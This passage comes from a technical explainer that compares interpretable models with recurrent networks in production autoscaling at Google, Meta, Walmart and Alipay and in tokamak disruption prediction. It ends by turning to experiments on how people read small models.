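where $\Delta$ is 1 if the limit would change and 0 if it would stay the same. The penalty for changes is there because a job with a new limit may no longer fit on its machine, and Google then has to move it or other jobs.

Suppose the averaged counts cover 100 readings, of which 60 are at 4 GB, 38 at 5 GB and 2 at 8 GB. With invented weights of 10 for an overrun and 1 for an underrun, the weighted totals before any penalty are as follows.

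| Limit | Readings above | Readings below | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 40 | 0 | 400 |
| 5 GB | 2 | 60 | 80 |
| 8 GB | 0 | 98 | 98 |

The limit with the lowest penalty is 5 GB. But if the limit is already 8 GB and changing it adds a penalty of 20, moving to 5 GB would bring the total to 100, so the model keeps 8 GB. An engineer can use this table to explain either decision to the job's owner. After choosing a limit, the model adds its safety margin.

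To choose a model, Autopilot keeps a running score for each one, based on the overruns, underruns and limit changes that the model would have caused. It picks the model with the lowest score after adding penalties for switching models and for changing the limit. For example, a model with a score of 90 does not replace the current one with a score of 100 if the penalties come to 15.

This comparison is possible because Autopilot can calculate afterwards how well almost any limit would have worked. If a job used 5 GB, a limit of 4 GB would have been too low. The insulin program in the previous section couldn't do this, because the patient's records included only the effects of the doses she took. Autopilot can't do it either when a limit is so low that the system kills part of the job, since nobody knows how much memory that part would have used.

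Autopilot's models carry information from one step to the next, as a recurrent network does. Each model keeps about 800 averaged counts when there are about 400 possible limits. The counts are readable, like the state of a Kalman filter, because engineers chose in advance what they mean.

### Unused memory and killed tasks

Rzadca and colleagues compared four groups of 5,000 jobs over a month. Slack is the share of the requested memory that a job does not use, and a task is one running copy of a job's program. The system kills a task as soon as it exceeds a hard limit, but kills a task that exceeds a soft limit only when the machine is running short of memory. The last column counts the days on which a job lost more than four tasks or a seventh of its tasks, whichever was larger.

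| Method | Average slack | Kills per task per day | Days with serious losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 862 |
| Manual, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 1,059 |
| Autopilot, moving window | 31% | 0.002 | 142 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | 0.013 | 109 |

The moving-window version uses a fixed formula. For most large jobs, it takes a high percentile of past memory use, halving the weight of each reading every 48 hours, and adds a margin of 10 to 15 per cent. This formula accounts for more of the reduction in slack than machine learning does. The learned version had over six times as many kills as the moving window but fewer days with serious losses. Rzadca and colleagues designed it to allow occasional kills in jobs that could tolerate them.

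Owners could choose whether to use Autopilot, and some may have kept manual limits on jobs that were hard to size, so these groups were not random samples of comparable jobs. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot. Average slack fell from 75 to 20 per cent, and the number of days on which a job had at least one kill fell from 348 to 48. But the switch also moved almost all of these jobs from hard limits to soft ones, which may explain part of the drop in kills.

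Before engineers switched their jobs to Autopilot, Google showed them the limits Autopilot would have set, to win their trust. They could see how it would have responded to daily cycles or a new version of their program. Google could have built trust in a recurrent network the same way, because the engineers were judging the limits themselves. Readable limits did not make every fault easy to find. One team blamed Autopilot when its job kept running out of memory, and found weeks later that the cause was a rare bug in its own program.

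The simpler formula is still used outside Google. Autopilot's moving window inspired the vertical autoscaler in Kubernetes. According to *VERA* (2026), the Kubernetes version recommends the 90th percentile of memory use over eight days, plus 15 per cent.

### Meta's forecasts, step by step

Gao, Poghosyan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling*, describe how Meta forecasts demand for its services half an hour ahead. For each forecast, the system collects the last four days of demand in half-hour intervals, which makes 192 data points. It fills in missing values, limits extreme ones, and splits each value $y_t$ into three parts:

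$$y_t = S_t + T_t + R_t .$$

$S_t$ is the daily pattern, $T_t$ is the slow trend, and $R_t$ is what remains. The method, called STL, finds the pattern and the trend by repeatedly fitting smooth curves to nearby points. Extending both by half an hour gives a first forecast.

A linear regression then predicts how much the remainder will change. It has ten features. Five are the changes in the remainder 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 steps earlier, or between 5 and 15 hours ago. The other five are the differences between the latest change and each of those earlier ones. With the predicted change written as $\widehat{\Delta R}_{t+1}$, the final forecast is

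$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = S_{t+1} + T_{t+1} + \lambda\,(R_t + \widehat{\Delta R}_{t+1}) .$$

The smoothing factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the correction the system applies. Suppose the pattern and trend add up to 985, the latest remainder is 20, the predicted change is 10 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The forecast is 985 + 0.5 × (20 + 10) = 1,000.

The autoscaler provides capacity for the forecast plus a margin, $\hat{y}_{t+1} + \alpha\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's errors on its training data and $\alpha$ is a multiplier engineers can set for each service. With a forecast of 1,000, a standard deviation of 40 and a multiplier of 2, the target is 1,080.

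If the errors follow a normal distribution with that spread, demand will exceed the target in about 2.3 per cent of half-hours, or roughly once a day. But models usually make larger errors on new data than on their training data. If the real spread were 60, the same margin of 80 would be too small in about 9 per cent of half-hours, or more than four times a day.

The system then discards the regression and fits a new one for the next forecast. Each cycle takes less than half a second, and Meta runs more than 900,000 an hour.

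### The test on nine services

Gao and colleagues tested several versions of the system on nine services. The previous version used the same ten features but a polynomial curve instead of STL. They also tried using a convolutional network, which applies small learned filters along the series, to produce features for the regression. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual demand.

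| Correction to the first forecast | Polynomial curve | STL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.97% | 8.30% |
| Regression on ten features | 8.21% | 6.68% |
| Regression on convolutional features | 7.71% | 7.23% |

The best version, STL with the ten hand-made features, had an error of 6.68 per cent, compared with 8.21 per cent for the previous system. The convolutional features reduced the error when the first forecast came from the polynomial, but with STL they did worse than the hand-made features. Gao and colleagues suggest that STL had already captured much of what the network would otherwise learn. Their result fits earlier findings that simple linear forecasters can match Transformers.

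The test was small, with about 38 forecasts per service covering the last fifth (19 hours) of each four-day record. Gao and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals, and the difference between 6.68 and 7.23 per cent could be due to chance.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues say that autoscaling often depends more on predicting whether demand will rise or fall than on keeping the forecast error small. STL without any correction got the direction right slightly more often (71.8 per cent of the time) than the version Meta adopted, which adds the ten features (69.9 per cent). The previous system got it right 49.1 per cent of the time.

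### Servers saved and limits on downscaling

Meta estimates that the forecasting system saves 118,000 servers a day compared with older models, which extrapolated a polynomial curve and took 24 to 48 hours to adjust to a change in demand. The new system adjusts within 60 to 90 minutes, so much of the saving may come from frequent refitting. The estimate also isn't specific to the STL version, because the system was in production before Meta replaced the polynomial.

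Because it adjusted quickly, the system sometimes removed so many servers at quiet times that the service risked running short when demand returned. Meta introduced the smoothing factor and a limit on how fast capacity can fall, and found that reducing capacity by at most 5 per cent per cycle worked well. A service with 1,000 servers can then drop to 950 after one half-hour cycle, and needs at least 14 cycles, or seven hours, to fall below 500. The limit would give the same protection if a recurrent network's forecast dropped suddenly.

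Service owners told Gao and colleagues that they trusted autoscaling more because it had become more accurate and transparent. They also asked for more control and more insight into what it was doing. Accuracy and transparency improved together, so we can't tell from these reports how much the readable models contributed to that trust. Meta had also introduced the system gradually. For its web service, it ran the new forecasts alongside the old ones for two weeks without acting on the new ones, then used them for 10, 50 and 100 per cent of traffic.

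### Why the companies kept their models simple

Google's and Meta's choice of simple models is weak evidence against recurrent networks. Rzadca and colleagues say they tried more advanced forecasting methods and concluded that most jobs did not need the extra complexity of ARMA, a simpler form of ARIMA. They mention recurrent networks among the alternatives but give no results for them. Memory use changed little from day to day, so a moving window reacted quickly enough. They also wanted parameters with simple meanings, so that engineers could predict the effect of changing one.

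Explainability was one of five requirements at Meta, along with easy maintenance, fast forecasts, frequent forecasts and the ability to handle many services. Gao and colleagues chose simple models mainly so that the system could refit them for every forecast without special hardware or staff to maintain them. With only 192 data points per service, a network with thousands of parameters, such as the 64-unit LSTM for the heated room, would probably also learn noise.

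But the data is scarce because Meta chose to fit each service separately to four days of records. A company could instead train one recurrent network on months of data from many services, as Amazon did with its forecaster DeepAR. Such a network could learn weekly patterns, which four days of records cannot contain. On a Saturday morning, Meta's window covers only Tuesday to Friday. This may make forecasts less accurate for services whose weekends differ from their weekdays, but the nine-service test was too short to detect such an effect.

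The speed argument against recurrent networks applies more to retraining them than to running them. In tests at Walmart, Abdulaal and colleagues measured a median time of 3 milliseconds for an LSTM forecast. The linear ARIMA model's median was 3.2 milliseconds, but its slowest 5 per cent of forecasts took at least 232 milliseconds, compared with 4.8 for the LSTM. ARIMA also used 17.4 GB of memory, while the LSTM used 0.7 GB. Meta's regression is fast because it is small and easy to fit, which is not true of every interpretable model.

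Alibaba's engineers also rejected large neural networks because they were inefficient, but their alternative was not readable either. *Practice of Alibaba Cloud on Elastic Resource Provisioning for Large-scale Microservices Cluster* (2023) proposes gradient-boosted trees. A person can read one small decision tree, but this method adds up the outputs of hundreds, which is too many to follow.

Meta's own regression is harder to interpret than you would expect of a model with ten weights. Let $\delta_t$ be the latest change in the remainder. For each lag $k$, the regression uses the features $\delta_{t-k}$ and $\delta_t - \delta_{t-k}$, which add up to $\delta_t$. An engineer could therefore add 1 to both weights at lag 10 and subtract 1 from both at lag 15 without changing any forecast. (The system rescales the features first, so the exact amounts would differ, but the problem remains.) The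 perfectly correlated inputs discussed earlier caused the same problem.

This problem has an easy solution. If $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the two weights at lag $k$, the correction equals

$$\Bigl(\sum_k m_k\Bigr)\delta_t + \sum_k (a_k - m_k)\,\delta_{t-k} ,$$

plus a constant. An engineer can read these six combined weights, one for the latest change and one for each earlier change, instead of the original ten.

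The constant refitting is a bigger obstacle because each service gets 48 sets of weights a day, at two forecasts an hour, and the system keeps none of them. To find out after a shortage why the forecast was too low, an engineer would have to refit the model from stored data. The daily pattern, the safety margin and the 5 per cent cap are easier to check, and the engineer may learn more about the shortage from them than from the weights.

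### Recurrent networks in autoscaling

The closest comparison under production conditions comes from Walmart. Abdulaal and colleagues ran identical copies of one service on traffic that mirrored real demand, with a different forecaster controlling each copy. They compared their own network, STARIXNet, with several other forecasters, including ARIMA and two recurrent networks. The violations below are the number of times a day that load or processor use exceeded its limit.

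| Forecaster | Load violations | Processor violations | Computing cost (LSTM = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1 | 1 | 42% |
| DeepAR (recurrent) | 2 | 2 | 41% |
| LSTM | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| STARIXNet | 0 | 0 | 39% |

ARIMA caused fewer violations than the LSTM at less than half the cost. But DeepAR, which is also recurrent, cost about as much as ARIMA, so recurrence alone can't explain the LSTM's high cost. The LSTM provided too much capacity at some times and too little at others, possibly because it was poorly tuned. Differences of one or two violations on a single service are too small to support a general ranking.

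Walmart uses STARIXNet for many of its critical services and reports savings of 10 to 50 per cent, depending on how each service scaled before. Its designers chose a non-recurrent neural network to avoid the extra computation that recurrent models need. The network, which is not readable, makes several forecasts, for instance from the time of day and from recent demand, and a separate, readable rule combines them.

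*OptScaler* (Zou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar combination deployed at Alipay, the payment company. A learned forecaster supplies future demand to a planner, which uses a linear estimate of how demand affects processor use and updates it with new measurements. Suppose each request per second adds 0.2 percentage points to a machine's processor use and the target is 50 per cent. Each machine can then handle 250 requests per second, so a forecast of 10,000 requests per second requires 40 machines. An engineer can check this calculation even without being able to tell why the forecast was 10,000.

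Confirmed cases of recurrent networks in production autoscalers are hard to find. Uber put a recurrent forecaster into production after it improved accuracy by more than 25 per cent over the classical model in the company's monitoring tool, but describes it as a forecasting system, not an autoscaler. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) presents an LSTM fast enough to forecast server demand more than once a minute, but treats its use in production as a future possibility.

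In *Learning to Remember*, Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026) tested recurrent controllers on two laboratory clusters, using recorded demand from Microsoft's Azure. Their best controller had two LSTM layers and a mechanism for weighting recent observations. It kept the average response time within 50 milliseconds in 98.8 per cent of one-minute intervals, using an average of 11.7 copies of the program. KEDA, a standard tool that scales with the request rate, stayed within the limit in every interval but used about 47 copies. A simpler controller with one LSTM layer used 1.3 copies but met the limit only 49.6 per cent of the time.

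The best controller chose a target for processor use, and the ordinary Kubernetes autoscaler adjusted the number of copies to try to maintain it. In every run, the controller chose 30 per cent at most steps. Shaikh and colleagues compared it with an ordinary autoscaler that had a fixed target of 50 per cent, but not with one fixed at 30 per cent, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a learned controller.

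The controller also reset its recurrent state at every step and read only the last eight observations, so nothing older than about eight minutes could affect its decision. When Shaikh and colleagues gave the trained network only the latest observation, the share of intervals within the limit on the first cluster fell from 99.3 to 97.7 per cent, and the average response time rose from 21.9 to 28.4 milliseconds. A linear controller could use the same eight observations as lag features, but the researchers did not test one.

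## Disruption alarms in fusion machines

Researchers have run both a random forest and a recurrent network in the control system of the DIII-D tokamak, a fusion machine in San Diego, to predict sudden losses of plasma early enough for the controller to respond. On recorded data from several machines, recurrent networks have often predicted these events better than random forests. But the ranking depends on how much history each model receives and how much warning the researchers require. Recorded data also can't show which model would prevent more damage.

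### What the alarm is for

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot, electrically charged gas, the plasma, away from its walls. It runs in separate discharges that last from about a tenth of a second to many seconds. In a disruption, the plasma loses its stored energy and current within milliseconds, which overheats the walls and puts large forces on the structure. Research machines survive many disruptions, but ITER, the much larger machine under construction in France, can tolerate only a few at full force.

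After an alarm, the control system can mitigate the disruption or try to avoid it. Mitigation usually means injecting a large amount of gas or frozen pellets to limit the damage, and it needs little warning. *Tokamak disruption prediction using different machine learning techniques* (Croonen, Amaya and Lapenta, 2020) allows 30 milliseconds for it, and *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks* (Zhu, Rea and colleagues, 2020) allows 50. Avoidance keeps the plasma stable or shuts it down gently, which takes longer. In a DIII-D experiment reported in *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025), it took about 200 milliseconds to redirect the heating and change the plasma.

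Mitigation is the same whatever the cause, so the probability of a disruption is enough to trigger it. Avoidance depends on the cause: more heating at the centre of the plasma may help if impurities are cooling it, but may do nothing if the plasma is too dense. An alarm for avoidance should therefore also indicate which actuator to use.

### The random forest at DIII-D

Researchers at MIT developed DPRF (disruption prediction using random forests). A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each grown with some randomness so that their errors differ. Granetz, Rea and colleagues (2019) describe a version with 500 trees and nine inputs in *Progress on applying machine learning to disruption prediction*. They trained it on about 5,300 discharges, 16 per cent of which ended in a disruption, and labelled the last 350 milliseconds before each disruption as dangerous. The output,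 which they call disruptivity, is a number between 0 and 1.

DPRF can divide each output exactly into contributions from its inputs. Each node in a tree contains some of the training samples, and a certain share of them are dangerous. As a new sample moves down the tree, this share changes at each decision, and the method attributes the change to the input used in that decision. The invented path below shows the calculation. The locked-mode signal measures a magnetic disturbance that has stopped rotating with the plasma, and $q_{95}$, the safety factor, describes how the magnetic field winds near the plasma's edge.

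| Decision | Dangerous share afterwards | Feature contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the tree | 0.20 | |
| Locked-mode signal above 3 | 0.45 | Locked mode +0.25 |
| $q_{95}$ below 3.5 | 0.75 | $q_{95}$ +0.30 |
| Density below 0.8 | 0.70 | Density −0.05 |
| Locked-mode signal above 6 | 0.80 | Locked mode +0.10 |

The locked-mode signal contributes a total of 0.35, $q_{95}$ contributes 0.30 and density contributes −0.05. These contributions and the starting share of 0.20 add up to the tree's output of 0.80. DPRF averages the outputs and the contributions over all 500 trees, so the sum still holds. The explanation is therefore faithful to the model, as it is with a linear model.

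But the contributions depend on the order in which a tree tests the features. Suppose the locked-mode signal is high in half of the samples and $q_{95}$ is independently low in half, and a sample is dangerous exactly when both are true. If a tree tests the locked mode first, the share of dangerous samples along a dangerous sample's path rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1, so the locked mode contributes 0.25 and $q_{95}$ contributes 0.5. Testing $q_{95}$ first swaps the two contributions. The Shapley value of each feature would be 0.375, and a forest comes close to that only if its trees use both orders about equally often.

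An input's contribution also doesn't show what would happen if the controller changed that input. In the example, raising $q_{95}$ above 3.5 would send the sample down another branch. A smaller share of the samples there are dangerous, but this one could still be dangerous.

### From contributions to actuators

DPRF's developers wanted each input's contribution to the prediction to guide the response. In one DIII-D discharge, disruptivity passed 60 per cent about 240 milliseconds before the disruption, and most of the rise came from the locked-mode signal, $q_{95}$ and density. To check whether such contributions reflected real causes, the MIT group manually identified the first sign of each of 263 disruptions. The first sign was a locked mode in 132 cases and radiation or stray material in 54. In *Interpretation of Machine Learning Disruption Predictions on DIII-D*, Montes, Rea and colleagues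 report that the inputs with the largest contributions correlated with these physical signs, and propose pairing each kind of prediction with a suitable actuator.

Later experiments connected DPRF to the actuators. *A Review of Machine Learning Applications to Disruptions* (Rea, Benjamin and colleagues, 2023) reports that DPRF triggered a fast shutdown at DIII-D when disruptivity crossed a set threshold, and that it also triggered gas injection and microwave heating. A separate controller can translate the contributions into changes in quantities it can adjust. *Interpretable data-driven disruption predictors to trigger avoidance and mitigation actuators* (2020) reports that DPRF triggered the mitigation system of China's EAST tokamak in dedicated experiments. By then the program computed each prediction and its contributions in less than 200 microseconds, so providing the contributions took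 away almost no warning time.

The predictions were less impressive. DPRF ran live for more than 900 discharges, and *A real-time machine learning-based disruption predictor in DIII-D* (2019) reports that it could detect almost all disruptions, with an average warning of a few hundred milliseconds, but only with many false alarms. In *Interpretable Disruption Prediction Using Random Forest on EAST and DIII-D*, Rea, Montes and colleagues report that, with a threshold tuned for control-room use, it caught 80 to 90 per cent of disruptions when alarms were simulated on DIII-D and EAST records, whereas ITER requires more than 95 per cent.

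Engineers could fix the causes of some of the false alarms. Many came in the first half second after the plasma current reached its steady level, when the control system could ignore the predictor. In another test, DPRF raised an alarm in about 7 per cent of the discharges that did not disrupt. Granetz and colleagues estimate that the rate would fall to 5 per cent without the cases where the plasma collapsed briefly and recovered, and to 3 per cent if the locked-mode sensor stopped picking up the field of nearby control coils. If an engineer sees that the locked-mode signal caused an alarm while those coils were on, they have a good reason to check the sensor.

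Granetz and colleagues call the forest a "white box", while Farre-Kaga and colleagues call such models "gray-box". "Gray-box" fits better. If each of the 500 trees had 100 decisions, the forest would contain 50,000 thresholds, too many for anyone to read. The forest's contributions explain one moment at a time, and only after it has made the prediction, whereas an engineer can predict how a short linear model will respond to conditions that haven't occurred yet.

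### The Fusion Recurrent Neural Network

Julian Kates-Harbeck, Alexey Svyatkovskiy and William Tang introduced the Fusion Recurrent Neural Network (FRNN) in *Nature* in 2019. Small convolutional networks first condense measurements taken at many points across the plasma. An LSTM then combines the results with single-valued signals, such as density, to produce a disruption score. *Implementation of AI/Deep Learning Disruption Predictor into a Plasma Control System* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original network, trained on DIII-D, could accurately predict disruptions on JET, a larger tokamak in Britain, but gives no figure for that accuracy.

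Zhu and colleagues measured how well a different recurrent network transfers between machines. Their score is the chance that the network rates a disruptive discharge as riskier than a safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.973 on EAST when trained on EAST's own records. It scored 0.788 when trained only on DIII-D and Alcator C-Mod, a small tokamak at MIT, and 0.819 when ten disruptive and ten safe discharges from EAST were added. A network trained on DIII-D and EAST scored only 0.564 on C-Mod.

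The score for EAST rose to 0.959 when the model was trained on all of EAST's safe discharges, only 20 of its disruptions and every disruption from the other two machines. Adding safe discharges from the other machines made the predictions worse. These results are encouraging for ITER, where operators could collect records of safe operation without damaging the machine, though it would still have to go through some disruptions.

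FRNN later ran alongside DPRF in DIII-D's control system, where it takes about a millisecond per prediction. Tang and colleagues also gave it a signal for rotating magnetic disturbances, which often slow down and lock before a disruption. The signal lengthened both the average and median warning times by more than 100 milliseconds. Although the network was supposed to need little feature engineering, it improved with an input that plasma physicists already knew was important.

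### How the sensitivity score works

To indicate the cause of an alarm, Tang and colleagues added a sensitivity score for each signal. They run the network once with all the real data and once more for each signal, with that signal replaced by a typical value from safe discharges. If $f$ is the network's output, $x$ the real data and $x^{(j)}$ the data with signal $j$ replaced, the score is

$$s_j = \bigl|\,f(x) - f(x^{(j)})\,\bigr| .$$

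If a network was trained to cope with missing signals, the replacement value is zero. The extra runs can be done in parallel, so they require more processors but little extra time.

Suppose the disruption score is 0.80. Replacing the core radiation with a typical value lowers it to 0.35, replacing $q_{95}$ lowers it to 0.60, and replacing the density raises it to 0.95. The sensitivity scores are the absolute changes, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.15, so they do not show that radiation and $q_{95}$ helped to cause the alarm while the density was reducing the risk. A controller that treated density as part of the problem could move it in the wrong direction. Keeping the sign of each change would be an easy improvement.

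The scores also need not add up to a meaningful total, and they can miss a cause that shows in two signals at once. If the network responds to the higher of two signals, and both are high, replacing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. This could explain why the locked-mode signal had a low sensitivity score in both of the discharges that Tang and colleagues analysed, even though locked modes were an important cause of both disruptions. The researchers suggest instead that the network had detected the danger earlier from more basic measurements, and the scores can't show which explanation is right.

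In one of these discharges, the scores followed the physics closely. Density scored highest while impurities were entering the plasma, and core radiation and $q_{95}$ scored highest when the alarm came. Tang and colleagues suggest that the control system could have heated the core to flush out the impurities, or raised $q_{95}$. They planned to connect the scores to the actuators later. Two well-chosen examples are much weaker evidence than the MIT group's check of DPRF against hundreds of disruptions.

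### Forests and recurrent networks on the same discharges

A published test of DPRF against FRNN on the same discharges is hard to find. Tang and colleagues mention that a random forest was already running in DIII-D's control system, but they don't compare its predictions with FRNN's. Several studies have compared other random forests with other recurrent networks.

In an early attempt by the MIT group with C-Mod data, a set of 32 recurrent networks detected about 55 per cent of disruptions at least 20 milliseconds in advance, and a forest detected about 25 per cent. But the networks also raised false alarms in 6 per cent of safe discharges, and the forest in 2 per cent. Among 1,000 discharges with 200 disruptions, that would mean 110 detections and 48 false alarms for the networks, and 50 detections and 16 false alarms for the forest. Lowering the forest's threshold would have increased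 both its detections and its false alarms, so these figures don't show which model is better.

Zhu and colleagues compared the models across all thresholds, and their recurrent network outperformed a carefully tuned forest on C-Mod, DIII-D and EAST. However, the network received the last ten readings of every signal, while forests of this type classify each moment separately. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the use of sequences. An engineer can also give a forest some history by adding lag features or averages over recent windows.

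Croonen and colleagues found no advantage for an LSTM over four other models on data from 1,170 disruptions at JET. The others were a random forest, boosted trees and two versions of a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. All five models scored similarly on a measure combining detection and precision, with the simpler support vector machine slightly ahead and boosted trees last. Even the slowest took only about half a millisecond per prediction, so computing time was not a reason to prefer any of them.

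Croonen and colleagues then replaced the ten inputs with six that should be comparable across tokamaks. The scores of the LSTM and the simpler support vector machine fell by about 0.15 and the forest's by 0.05, which put the forest first. This is weak evidence of how the models would perform on a new machine, because they were all trained and tested on JET. The examples of safe plasma also came from earlier in discharges that later disrupted, so the study can't show how often the models would raise an alarm in a normal discharge.

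### A forest with history

The most informative comparison is in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026), which tests a random forest against several recurrent networks built on a GRU. The random forest used 63 features computed from recent windows of nine signals. The first recurrent network was trained to recognise a disruption in the near future, and the second was trained on the whole time remaining until the disruption. The scores below reflect how many of the discharges that a model ranks as most dangerous disrupt. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of discharges that disrupt, about 0.15 on DIII-D and 0.2 on C-Mod.

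| Machine and required warning | Random forest | Recurrent, near future | Recurrent, whole time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Mod, 40 ms | 0.722 | 0.696 | 0.562 |
| DIII-D, 40 ms | 0.807 | 0.819 | 0.725 |
| EAST, 40 ms | 0.907 | 0.975 | 0.922 |
| C-Mod, 300 ms | 0.270 | 0.279 | 0.230 |
| DIII-D, 300 ms | 0.377 | 0.315 | 0.504 |
| EAST, 300 ms | 0.547 | 0.403 | 0.770 |

With 40 milliseconds of warning, the forest and the better recurrent network performed too similarly to rank on C-Mod and DIII-D, but the network was clearly better on EAST. The two models used the same nine signals only on C-Mod. The network received three more on DIII-D and EAST, which may explain part of its lead on EAST.

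The network's score on DIII-D fell from 0.819 to 0.678 when it had no recurrent state and only the last 50 milliseconds of readings. Its score also depended on an unusual way of labelling the training data. On DIII-D, the label was 1 in the last 40 milliseconds before a disruption and 0 more than 120 milliseconds before it, with a smooth curve in between that gave 0.27 at 80 milliseconds. With ordinary labels that switched from 0 to 1 at 40 milliseconds, the same network scored 0.686, well below the forest.

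At 300 milliseconds the predictions were much worse, and on C-Mod they were little better than chance. Koshizuka and Yaguchi had tuned all the models for the 40-millisecond deadline, so some of this loss may be avoidable. It is still a problem for using feature contributions to choose an actuator, because contributions are most useful for avoidance, which needs the early alarms that are least reliable.

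Retraining changed the network's alarms far more than the forest's. Koshizuka and Yaguchi trained the network three times on the same DIII-D data, changing only the random starting point and choosing a new alarm threshold each time. The three runs had combined scores for detection and precision of 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61. An operator would have to test each retrained network before connecting it to an actuator.

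### ADITYA, EAST and HL-3

Recent work has moved towards Transformers, so it provides less evidence about recurrent networks. *Early Prediction of Current Quench Events in the ADITYA Tokamak* (2025) compared a Transformer with an LSTM at warning times of 5 to 20 milliseconds on ADITYA, an Indian tokamak whose discharges last only about 120 milliseconds. The Transformer detected more disruptions at every warning time, with slightly lower precision.

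In *Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) returned to a random forest for ADITYA because they considered the Transformer too hard to interpret. They summarised six signals from the start of each discharge with statistics such as the average, the variance and a measure of the fluctuations' complexity. Using the first 40 milliseconds, the forest detected 80 of 108 disruptive discharges and raised false alarms in 23 of 128 others. They did not test a recurrent network on the same data.

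The features are only partly interpretable. Agarwal and colleagues used a single decision tree to choose the most important ones. Of the 12 features the tree chose from the first 30 milliseconds of data, only five remained when 5 more milliseconds were added. They interpret such changes as a sign of how disruptions develop, but many of the features probably overlap, so the tree's choices may be as unstable as the weights on correlated inputs.

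*Hierarchical Multi-to-Single-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Disruption Prediction in EAST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a large Transformer on sensor signals and video, then trains a smaller one to imitate it from the signals alone. The smaller model detected 22 of 24 disruptions and raised false alarms in 2 of 73 safe discharges. The same kind of model trained without video detected 23 disruptions but raised 6 false alarms. On a separate set of discharges, the smaller model's detection rate fell from 92 to 75 per cent and its false alarm rate rose from 3 to 11 per cent, so the first results were too favourable.

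Chen and colleagues also cite work on HL-3, a newer Chinese tokamak, in which deep learning models gave reliable warnings after training on limited data. This result matters to operators of new machines, who can't wait for thousands of disruptions to train a model, but it doesn't show whether a forest would have needed more data or less.

### Alarms and avoided damage

An operator choosing between the models has to weigh the harm from missed disruptions against the harm from needless stops. In the tests by Koshizuka and Yaguchi, the DIII-D records included 225 disruptive and 1,324 safe discharges. Averaged over three training runs, the better recurrent network gave timely warning of about 92 disruptions and raised about 14 false alarms in safe discharges. The forest gave timely warning of about 62 and raised about 2 false alarms. If every timely alarm prevented all damage, the network would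 prevent 30 more disruptions but raise 12 more false alarms. It would then be the better choice whenever a disruption does more than 0.4 times as much harm as a needless stop, as it certainly would on ITER.

A timely alarm doesn't prevent all damage, because mitigation also puts some stress on the machine and an attempt at avoidance can fail. If the forest's contributions led the controller to the right actuator more often, the forest might prevent more damage even if it detected fewer disruptions. None of these studies measured that, and it is hard to tell from live records because after an alarm has stopped a discharge, nobody knows whether the plasma would have disrupted.

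Not every alarm needs an explanation. On ADITYA, the planned response is always to keep one part of the power supply switched off. In the DIII-D experiment by Farre-Kaga and colleagues, an opaque but non-recurrent neural network predicted tearing modes, magnetic disturbances that can lead to disruptions. When the risk was high, the controller always responded by aiming microwave heating at the place where these modes form. The researchers chose this response before the experiment, so the controller could act without an explanation of why the risk had risen.

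The network that ran had strongly related inputs, such as overall pressure and the pressure at each point, which made it unclear how much credit each input deserved for a prediction. The researchers therefore trained a second network on fewer inputs and explained its predictions afterwards with Shapley values. These explanations may teach physicists something about tearing modes, but they do not show why the first network acted as it did.

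The experiment suggests a way to compare predictors by their results. In a reference discharge without the correction, a tearing mode appeared 0.4 seconds after the network predicted it. In three later discharges under the same unstable conditions, the controller redirected the heating and no tearing mode appeared. Researchers could similarly repeat a risky discharge, alternating control between DPRF and FRNN and withholding DPRF's contributions from the controller in some repeats. Comparing the repeats would show whether knowing the cause leads to a better response.

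## Experiments with people who use interpretable models

Seeing a small model's weights helps people predict its output, but experiments have not shown that it makes them follow the model more closely when it is right. In some experiments, seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes. These are three separate outcomes. A caretaker who can read the heated room's model might work out that it will forecast 20.2 °C (simulation), act on the forecast when it is sound (appropriate reliance), or realise that it is wrong because someone has opened a window (error detection). Most participants were laypeople or students, and there is much less evidence from working operators.

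### Predicting the model's output

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people online to work out the outputs of three small models by hand. The models were a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) and a neural network with only a few units. Each had two to five inputs, which were numbers with no real-world meaning. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet one multiplication at a time. They then had to predict the output if one input changed, without space to redo the calculation.

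Every question had a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing would be right about half the time on each task. The table shows the share of correct answers from the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried.

| Model | Original inputs | One input changed | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

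If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, about 55 per cent of people knew how the changed input affected the tree's output, about 25 per cent knew for the logistic regression and 7 per cent for the network. The tree was clearly the easiest to follow, but the logistic regression was hard for most people. Trees also became harder to follow as the path to the answer grew longer.

Some participants spent more than half an hour on the network. The 64-unit LSTM for the heated room needs about 19,000 multiplications per time step, which would take a person about 26 hours at five seconds each.

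*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with a linear model's help. In the first experiment, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. The researchers chose weights and apartments so that both models gave the same predictions in almost every case. Any difference in participants' behaviour therefore came from the model's presentation.

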